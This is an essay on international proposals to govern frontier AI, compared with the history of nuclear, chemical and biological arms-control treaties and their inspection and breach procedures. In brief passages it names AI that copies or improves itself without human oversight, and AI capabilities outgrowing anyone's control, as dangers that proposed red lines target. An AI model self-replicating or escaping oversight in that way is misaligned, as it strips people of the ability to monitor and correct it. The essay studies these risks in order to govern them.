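# AI governance proposals and the record of arms-control treaties

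## The weapons treaties and the AI proposals that resemble them

Arms control is agreement between states to limit or give up particular weapons, usually by treaty and usually with some way of checking compliance. Three treaties cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Each has around 190 States Parties (states legally bound by the treaty), which is almost every state in the world.

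Since 2023, company executives, campaigners and researchers have called for international rules on the most capable AI systems. Many of their proposals have counterparts in arms-control treaties: an agency with inspectors, limits that outsiders can check, outright bans and regular reports. The usual model is nuclear. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and wrote that nuclear models "appear dominant" in AI governance, particularly in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Hatz bases that judgement on other surveys of the field, since the 43 works were selected for using the nuclear comparison.

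### How the three treaties work

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping its obligations. For example, a camera monitors a pond of spent reactor fuel, and an inspector verifies compliance by comparing the footage with the plant's records and concluding that no fuel has gone missing. All three treaties have to deal with dual-use technology, which serves both permitted and prohibited purposes. Enriched uranium is used in power stations and, at higher enrichment, in bombs, and the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen.

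The NPT divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, promise not to give such weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them. Under the treaty text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, this second class must also accept safeguards, which consist of accounting, seals, surveillance and inspection of their civil nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, before the treaty existed. In return, all parties keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty has no article on what follows a breach. Under the procedure in the IAEA's statute, which Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting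 and the Iran Case* describes, inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who reports it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it must inform the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. A state may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The CWC forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that the OPCW has only about 100 inspectors, and that the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. OPCW inspectors have overseen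 the destruction of every stockpile that states declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. A State Party that suspects another of hiding something can demand a "challenge inspection", but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). After a breach, the conference of States Parties can suspend the offender's rights under the convention, recommend collective measures, and bring the gravest cases before the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

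The BWC is the shortest of the three treaties, and it bans the most with the least administrative support. Its 189 States Parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, and to destroy any they hold or convert them to peaceful use. It has no inspectorate, and an attempt to negotiate one failed in 2001. It does have an office of four people in Geneva. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists the office's tasks as supporting meetings and handling the yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, that States Parties are meant to exchange. A state that suspects a violation can call for consultations or ask the Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, ran an offensive programme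 until at least 1992.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Who checks | Where a suspected breach goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons (most states); passing them on (nuclear-weapon states) | IAEA | IAEA Board of Governors, then the General Assembly and Security Council |
| CWC | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | OPCW | Conference of States Parties, which can take grave cases to the UN |
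| BWC | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons | No inspectorate | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council |

All three routes can end at the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. Few cases reach the Council. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna disarmament research centre, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the IAEA's history up to that year. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), 23 of the 35 members voted in favour. China and Russia, which can also veto action in the Council, voted against, as did Niger. States have used the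 BWC's complaint procedure once, in 2022, when Russia made a debunked accusation about laboratories in Ukraine.

### The AI proposals, May 2023 to July 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies. Many proposals focus on compute because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the advanced ones, whereas data and algorithms are very hard to control. In CyberScoop's July 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the researcher Lennart Heim said this sort of control was not ideal but was the best option available.

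The main proposals, in order of date, with the treaty idea that each most resembles:

- 22 May 2023. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its inspectors would examine any project above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start voluntarily. Closest treaty idea: the international inspectorate.

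- June 2023. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed an agency of this kind. Two disarmament researchers, Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, objected within weeks and suggested a scientific panel like the one on climate change. Closest treaty idea: again the inspectorate.

- November 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered draft treaty text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with provisions that draw on the NPT and the CWC. Closest treaty idea: a prohibition with verification attached.

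- March 2024. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere issued a statement in Beijing calling for red lines, that is, AI capabilities or uses that nobody should ever develop or allow. One example was AI that copies or improves itself without human oversight. Closest treaty idea: the categorical ban.

- May 2024. At a summit in Seoul leading AI companies pledged to set out the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Closest treaty idea: the BWC's confidence-building measures, with companies in the place of states.

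- 2024. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, combined domestic regulation of frontier AI with wide sharing of its benefits and a joint refusal to supply essential inputs to states outside the arrangement. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech by President Eisenhower that led to the IAEA. Closest treaty idea: the peaceful-uses clause, backed by export controls.

- June 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presented the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with technical inspections. A month later *Verifying International Agreements on AI* worked out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. Closest treaty idea: safeguards.

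- September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people signed, among them Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. The organisers name all three weapons treaties as evidence that such agreements are possible. Closest treaty idea: the categorical ban, with an IAEA-style body to check it.

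- October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public support. AI Safety Newsletter put the number of signatures above 50,000. Closest treaty idea: the BWC's ban on a whole category of weapon, except that the BWC has no condition for lifting it.

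- November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full agreement under a council that the United States and China would lead. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners could not keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about half a million dollars' worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Closest treaty idea: nuclear safeguards, with chips in the place of uranium.

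- June 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working at Uppsala University from a database of 33 arms-control treaties, recommended a new inspectorate whose staff would watch electricity and chip-export data continuously and visit sites when something looked wrong. Closest treaty idea: the OPCW.

- 28 July 2026. Employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal to the US government. Closest treaty idea: the technical work on verification that comes before a treaty.

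Several of these proposals would restrict systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times their proposed limit. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, is much shorter and asks for much less, but its signatories are closer to the technology than those of any earlier appeal. A copy from the day after publication had 1,171 names, and Willison, a software developer and widely read blogger, later found 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 post.

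The signatories say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They argue that if the companies succeed, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and society may then want the option to buy time. They say that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They therefore ask Washington to support an international effort to build those tools, so that governments and companies could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

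The signatories name no agency, threshold or prohibition. They also do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might be the reason. Anthropic had recently suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of one of its models. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved.

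### The charge of reinvention

Most of the people behind these proposals work in or around AI. Laboratory leaders wrote the 2023 OpenAI post and signed the 2026 letter. Campaigners organised the superintelligence statement and the red-lines call, which two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage together. The detailed schemes come from academics and from researchers at institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, where Scher and colleagues work.

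Diplomats negotiate arms-control treaties and then spend years trying to repair them. In 2025, for example, Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil chaired the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, with vice-chairs from France and Georgia. International civil servants carry out the inspections, and governments, sitting on bodies such as the IAEA's Board, decide whether a state has broken the rules.

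The charge of reinvention grows out of this separation. The charge is that people who want to govern AI have borrowed arms-control ideas, such as inspectorates, bans and yearly reports, without studying how they fared when states tried them, and that they would have drafted different proposals if they had. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, comes close to making this charge. Writing for the European Leadership Network, a security-policy organisation, Jones calls the AI proposals of governments, companies and civil society "siloed" and largely voluntary, and urges nuclear policy experts to help shape them. Afina and Lewis make a different complaint, as does the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. Their complaint is that the nuclear model fits AI badly, which could be true however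 much treaty history its advocates had read.

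## Did writers on AI governance ignore arms-control history?

Researchers on AI governance mostly did not ignore arms-control history. Several had published studies of it before OpenAI's leaders proposed "something like an IAEA" in May 2023, and more followed. But the best-known public appeals mention the treaties in one line or not at all. The researchers also read much more about nuclear weapons than about biological ones, and they paid little attention to the rules treaty members use to make decisions.

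### What reinvention can mean

Three different things go by the name of reinvention, and they are not equally blameworthy.

Some writers invoke an arms-control agency without examining its record. A proposal for an IAEA for AI that ignores what the IAEA's inspectors have missed relies on the agency's reputation without accounting for its failures. Using an existing agency as a model is not itself a mistake. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the founders of the OPCW modelled it on the IAEA. But writers who use such a model also need to examine how the original has worked.

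Other writers arrive at the same design on their own. People who need to check a promise will eventually think of reports, visits and penalties, so the similarity shows only that they faced a similar problem. The July 2026 letter from laboratory employees may be an example. Its signatories want governments to build the tools for slowing AI development before anyone negotiates limits. Arms controllers once did much the same. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). It is unclear whether the letter's drafters had this group in mind.

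Still others know the record but set it aside because they think AI is too different. For that reason, the disarmament researchers Afina and Lewis preferred a scientific panel to an inspectorate in 2023, though their judgement may be wrong.

### The argument and its gaps

Set out in full, the charge runs like this:

1. Proposals for governing AI have counterparts in weapons treaties.
2. The authors of the proposals did not use the record of those treaties.
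3. That record bears on AI.
4. So the proposals are worse than they could have been.

The arms-control counterparts are real, but many proposals also draw on other models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched four possible organisations, drawing on nuclear safeguards, the UN climate panel, the CERN physics laboratory, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the agency that sets standards for civil aviation. States already refuse flights from places that lack the aviation agency's certification. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict AI imports on the same principle, an idea that may not come from any weapons treaty.

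The conclusion also follows only if knowing the record would have changed the draft, which it sometimes would have. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA's earlier safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A drafter who knows this will provide for searches for secret data centres from the start.

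On other points, no clear lesson can be drawn from the record. Baker studied nuclear verification and reached a qualified optimism about AI treaties. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) studied treaty violations from Versailles onwards and concluded the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Knowing the history doesn't guarantee a good result either. The diplomats at the 2026 review conference of the NPT presumably knew the treaty's history as well as anyone. According to Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, the diplomats removed every reference to AI from the draft final document and then failed to agree on the document.

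### What the researchers read

The claim that writers on AI governance did not use the history of arms control can be tested against their texts and bibliographies. Hatz's 43 works on nuclear history and AI refute the broadest version of the claim, that none of these writers used it. Individual works show how much of that history their writers had read.

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. Norms can slow or counter proliferation once institutions uphold them. Organised communities of experts can initiate arms control. And many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", which result more from a system's complexity than from any particular mistake, so promises of "meaningful human control" offer little assurance. Maas's bibliography includes Emanuel Adler's study of the experts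 who spread the idea of nuclear arms control, Scott Sagan's work on nuclear accidents and an assessment of whether the NPT works. It lists no titles about the biological or chemical weapons treaties.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the discussions from 1944 to 1951 about placing atomic energy under international control. Among their nine lessons is that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy, though support for them may be brief and partly cynical. They also conclude that secrecy is an obstacle, that technical experts have influence but opponents can dismiss them as politically innocent, and that governments mostly muddle through.

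Zaidi and Dafoe are careful about how much one episode can prove. A single shock could have changed the outcome, so they draw more on the decisions made along the way than on the final failure. They rely mainly on other historians, and since less has been written about the Soviet side, their account focuses more on Washington. They also list ways AI differs: private companies lead its development, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are harder to see. They conclude that none of the historical cases offers "a clean analogy".

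Researchers on military AI have examined a wider range of arms-control history. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, published in October 2022 by the Washington think tank CNAS, has 16 pages of main text followed by 27 pages of case studies of historical attempts at arms control. A journal article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), attributes success and failure to whether states want a limit and whether that limit is feasible. Whether they want one depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Both works concern military AI, while most of the proposals since 2023 concern frontier AI in general.

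Ho and colleagues are the most interesting case because they include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as political scientists who study international institutions. Their 51 references include Zaidi and Dafoe's paper, an article on the IAEA's fuel bank, a study of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*. They mention the CWC and the BWC in part of one sentence, as examples of how hard it is to negotiate verification. A separate article by Law and Ho, *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (2023), examines the IAEA's double task of promoting nuclear technology and controlling it. They cite a scholarly history of the agency and two studies of the link between civil nuclear assistance and the spread of nuclear weapons, so they did not rely on the agency's own account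 of itself.

Baker's study is narrower and much deeper. It covers three families of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each family, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, although earlier, weaker systems did fail. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since Baker knows of only a few serious attempts to cheat against the strongest systems. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of checking large AI training runs would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. Governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited first system that they could expand.

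Wasil and colleagues asked the same four questions, on purpose, powers, governance and non-compliance, about the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the BWC. Their first lesson is that an AI agreement will probably need to be founded on effective verification. Much of their evidence comes from the BWC, whose members relied on one another's reports, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet programme. They also note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the BWC out of concern for proprietary information. Covering five regimes in one paper left little room for detail, and they at one point call the IAEA's Board of Governors its "Board of Directors".

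Krawec (2026), by contrast, covers only the IAEA's safeguards department. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec lists 24 tools that the department's staff use to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, and looks for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI, but observes that people who reject the idea usually argue from broad differences between nuclear technology and AI and seldom examine the tools.

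### Why nuclear history dominates

| Work | Nuclear history | Biological weapons | How members take decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas | Norms, expert communities, accidents | No title in the bibliography | Not among the three lessons |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | Negotiations over atomic energy, 1944–1951 | Left for later study | The Soviet demand for a veto |
| Ho and colleagues | IAEA, its fuel bank, a missile treaty | Part of one sentence | Wide membership against speed |
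| Baker | Three families of treaties | Outside the subject | Pressures on those who negotiate inspections |
| Wasil and colleagues | IAEA, START | One of five case studies | Described, but no lesson about consensus |
| Krawec | 24 IAEA tools | Outside the subject | Outside the subject |

There is good reason to prefer nuclear examples, because most of states' experience with verification comes from nuclear agreements. Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements and over 50 years of experience in applying them. Outside the nuclear field, Baker counts only two major agreements of this kind since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

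A study of verified treaties must leave out the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members tried and failed to agree on verification. Frontier AI has no verified treaty either, so in that respect it is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear material.

Familiarity is a less scholarly reason for concentrating on nuclear policy. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear policy to represent chemical, biological and radiological policy "for simplicity". They give three grounds for this focus: the stakes are comparable, nuclear policy has the longest record of hostile superpowers building verification, and AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The third ground supports using nuclear examples to explain an argument to AI researchers, but it isn't evidence that those examples fit AI best.

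The BWC has had some attention outside journals. A forum post, *Lessons for AI governance*, described parallels between the convention and AI. One reader, who was writing a doctoral thesis on how nuclear, biological and cyber arms control could inform AI governance, replied that the subject needed more work.

Writers on AI governance have paid the least attention to how arms-control bodies make decisions. Wasil and colleagues note that the START commissions and the Wassenaar Arrangement both decide by consensus, and that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to Wassenaar's export-control lists. Yet none of their five lessons deals with consensus. Their lesson on governance is about how to share seats between powerful states and the rest of the world, and it doesn't address what happens when one member objects.

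### From the studies to the public appeals

The most famous borrowing came from OpenAI, whose own staff were in touch with the scholarship. Its May 2023 post invoked the IAEA without discussing how the agency had fared. Two months later, Ho and colleagues published a paper that cited the post, with Miles Brundage of OpenAI as a co-author. They had discussed early work at a seminar in September 2022. The post's omission is weak evidence of what its three authors knew, since company blog posts rarely carry footnotes.

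The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes more use of treaties, but only as encouragement. The BWC shows that states can agree on a prohibition, but the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for some 17 years after the ban took effect. That matters at least as much to a campaign that wants robust enforcement. Some of the call's supporters certainly knew this history, since a former head of the OPCW signed it.

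Treaty history is much easier to find in the longer proposals, such as the 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The short texts, which are the ones ministers and journalists read, contain less of it, partly because a letter written to attract a thousand signatures has no room for case studies.

The scholarship has reached activists and students, but unevenly. BlueDot's compilation *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints parts of Zaidi and Dafoe. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, says that proposals on AI should draw on the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for an international atomic authority, and on the later US–Soviet SALT agreements. Yet in June 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, still saw a need for a post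 called *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, though the contributor was unsure which of the plan's lessons mattered most.

Treaty bodies have no formal way to pass on their experience. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* describes an international body with deep expertise but no authority over AI companies, which have great capabilities and no international obligations. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026, for instance, provides for risk reports and outside review, but it is voluntary and the company wrote it itself.

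### Arms-control specialists turn to AI

Arms-control specialists also brought a good deal of their knowledge to AI governance in 2026. In April the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear-disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden, ran a research sprint on arms control and AI governance. About 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked for two days with the centre's treaty data. They met online, according to *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues. The team behind that paper consisted of former participants in a youth disarmament forum.

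One team asked whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Another, in a piece from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), urged governments to stop waiting for consensus on military AI and to form a coalition of the willing before armed forces come to depend on autonomous systems. Andersson Sundén and colleagues and Chennery and colleagues both studied who should carry out inspections. The teams worked quickly, and the main findings of Andersson Sundén and colleagues concern what treaties provide for, which is easier to code in a database than how well the provisions worked. Still, the participants started with the arms-control record and reasoned from it to AI, whereas most AI proposals start with a danger and turn to precedent afterwards.

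In the same month, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held a larger meeting in Pacific Grove, California, with more than 100 experts from universities, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry. The organisers named the process after Asilomar, where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Shaw and colleagues, all affiliated with the center, write that AI developers, governments and security experts each understand only part of the problem and have no standing forum for sharing what they know. Several leading AI companies have endorsed the process, and a second conference is due in April 2027. The seven principles it has produced cover only AI's effects on nuclear and biological security, not frontier AI as a whole.

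Law and Ho cited a history of the IAEA by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has since taken up the comparison herself. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation*, she asks whether AI is really having the "Oppenheimer moment" that some commentators describe.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that arms control is currently unprepared for frontier AI, and that AI researchers must therefore take a leading part in developing the field. On this view, arms-control specialists have as much to learn as the writers on AI governance they criticise.

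### Does the record bear on AI?

People have doubted the comparison since the first proposals appeared. CyberScoop wrote in 2023 that it was far from certain that the lessons of the nuclear era would carry over. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) reports that some people find the analogies valuable for understanding competition over AI, while others think they distract from the new frameworks that AI needs. McNamara also finds it ironic that the analogies came back into fashion just as several of the treaties were collapsing.

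Daley takes a middle position, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some Cold War agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. Zaidi and Dafoe make the related point that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state is sure it can strike back after an attack, while AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading state would have little reason to accept limits, even with good inspectors. So the treaties cannot show that rivals will want an AI agreement, but if rivals do want one, the treaties can help them work out what an outsider can observe, what else inspectors would learn, and how much doubt a government will tolerate.

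Dodge and Hochberg reject the analogy altogether. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over what goes into it: chips, factories, talent and electricity. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny those inputs to China. (The section of their essay that contains the phrase "category error" was, they disclose, largely written by Anthropic's model Claude.)

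Dodge and Hochberg's point about models is sound, but it does not extend easily to hardware. They say that computing time is not amenable to inspections or ceilings, yet they want strict controls on chips, including those already sold, which would require somebody to count and trace them. They also use German and Soviet treaty violations as evidence against AI agreements, which assumes that the arms-control record is relevant to AI. Their remaining objection is political. They argue that China would cheat and the United States would not, and a better analogy would not answer that objection.

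Other writers make a similar distinction. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it gave off. No comparable measurement exists for the harm an AI system might do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a chemical weapons inspector can establish whether sarin is present, but an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. They overstate the contrast a little, because the OPCW also has to deal with chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses.

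Krawec's results suggest that the answer varies by tool. The IAEA keeps a database of news, trade and scientific publications about nuclear programmes, and Krawec thinks independent researchers could build one for AI soon, without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, since AI companies already publish some information about their models. A full inventory of the hardware in every data center gets a low rating for now because, although the method would transfer well enough, no authority exists that could demand the list.

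## An international agency on the model of the IAEA

An "IAEA for AI" usually means an international body that would set safety standards for advanced AI, check whether developers meet them and spread the technology's benefits. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, gives roughly this definition and adds that some versions would track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. The phrase covers four jobs, which need very different powers:

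| Job | Nuclear version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | IAEA safety standards, mostly advisory | Common tests and limits for frontier models |
| Inspecting | IAEA safeguards, compulsory for most states | Audits of developers, checks on chips and data centres |
| Promoting civil use | IAEA technical cooperation | Help for states that have no frontier AI |
| Owning the dangerous technology | An international authority proposed in 1946 and never created | A single international laboratory |

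Experts with a good reputation can set standards. Inspection is harder to arrange because governments have to let outsiders into sensitive buildings. Governments would have to hand over the technology for an international agency to own it.

Ownership still has prominent supporters. Wasil describes the "Island" proposal of Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, in which a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility and such research would be banned everywhere else. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has backed a similar "CERN for AI" that would operate in the last few years before human-level AI. Either laboratory would also need inspectors to find unauthorised projects elsewhere.

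OpenAI's 2023 post proposed an agency that would combine standards with inspection and could also restrict the deployment of a model. The IAEA has no comparable power. It cannot order a government to shut down a reactor, and its safety standards bind only its own operations and the projects it assists.

The IAEA also responds to emergencies, a less famous job that Wasil thinks is worth copying. It runs a centre that passes on news of nuclear accidents and arranges help. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states adopted a convention that requires its parties to report accidents whose fallout could cross a border.

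### From the Baruch Plan to compulsory inspections

The first American plan for controlling atomic energy relied on international ownership. In March 1946 a group of State Department advisers led by David Lilienthal, a public-utilities administrator, argued that inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make material for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each government with such a plant intended. The advisers proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that produce bomb material, leaving safer work to nations. Inspectors could then treat any such plant outside the authority's control as a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

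President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that punishment for violators should be certain and that no state should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that states should ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and that the veto should stay.

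Each side's plan would have left the other exposed. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had the only bombs, while the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Hogarth's proposed island follows the same reasoning as Lilienthal's proposed authority and would probably provoke the same dispute over who gives up what first.

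President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to civil projects. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower presented this as a way to share civil technology and prevent the spread of weapons. In her view, it was also an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side and shape the new world order. She sees a similar contest for leadership among those now writing rules for AI.

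The Soviet Union at first insisted on a ban on weapons but later joined the drafting. A conference of about 80 states adopted the agency's statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The statute let inspectors examine only projects that the agency supported or that states chose to submit. Most countries bought reactors and fuel directly from the big suppliers, so the planned uranium bank was little used.

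The NPT made safeguards compulsory in 1970, but only for states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states voluntarily let inspectors into some of their civil plants.

### How the agency handles a breach

The IAEA's statute and its later practice give a fairly settled sequence:

1. Inspectors notice something wrong, such as uranium traces where a government declared no uranium. They ask for an explanation and, if it does not satisfy them, for documents, samples or further visits. This can take years.
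2. The director-general reports the unresolved matter to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. A simple majority is enough, and no member has a veto. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to put things right and reports the case to the Security Council.
4. The Board can impose modest penalties of its own. It can cut off the agency's help and ask for the return of material that the agency supplied. It can also recommend suspending the state's rights as a member, but that takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where all the agency's members sit.
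5. The Security Council decides whether to go further. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, but a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it. National governments then have to put the sanctions into effect, as Wasil and colleagues note.

### Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year and reported nothing amiss. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, and did some of the work at Tuwaitha, the complex the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had no practical way to look into the other buildings there. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors nearly unlimited access.

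The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and certain exports. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but it is voluntary. Among the states that caused the most concern, North Korea and Syria had no protocol in force when inspectors were investigating them, and Iran stopped applying its own in 2021.

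Inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration before the protocol existed. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. They asked to examine two undeclared sites, which American satellite photographs suggested held nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993, and the Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze plutonium production under IAEA monitoring for about eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a bomb in October 2006, 13 years after the Board's report.

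The agency learned of a suspected nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert only after Israel bombed the building in September 2007. Inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused most further access. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed the move, and the Council took no action.

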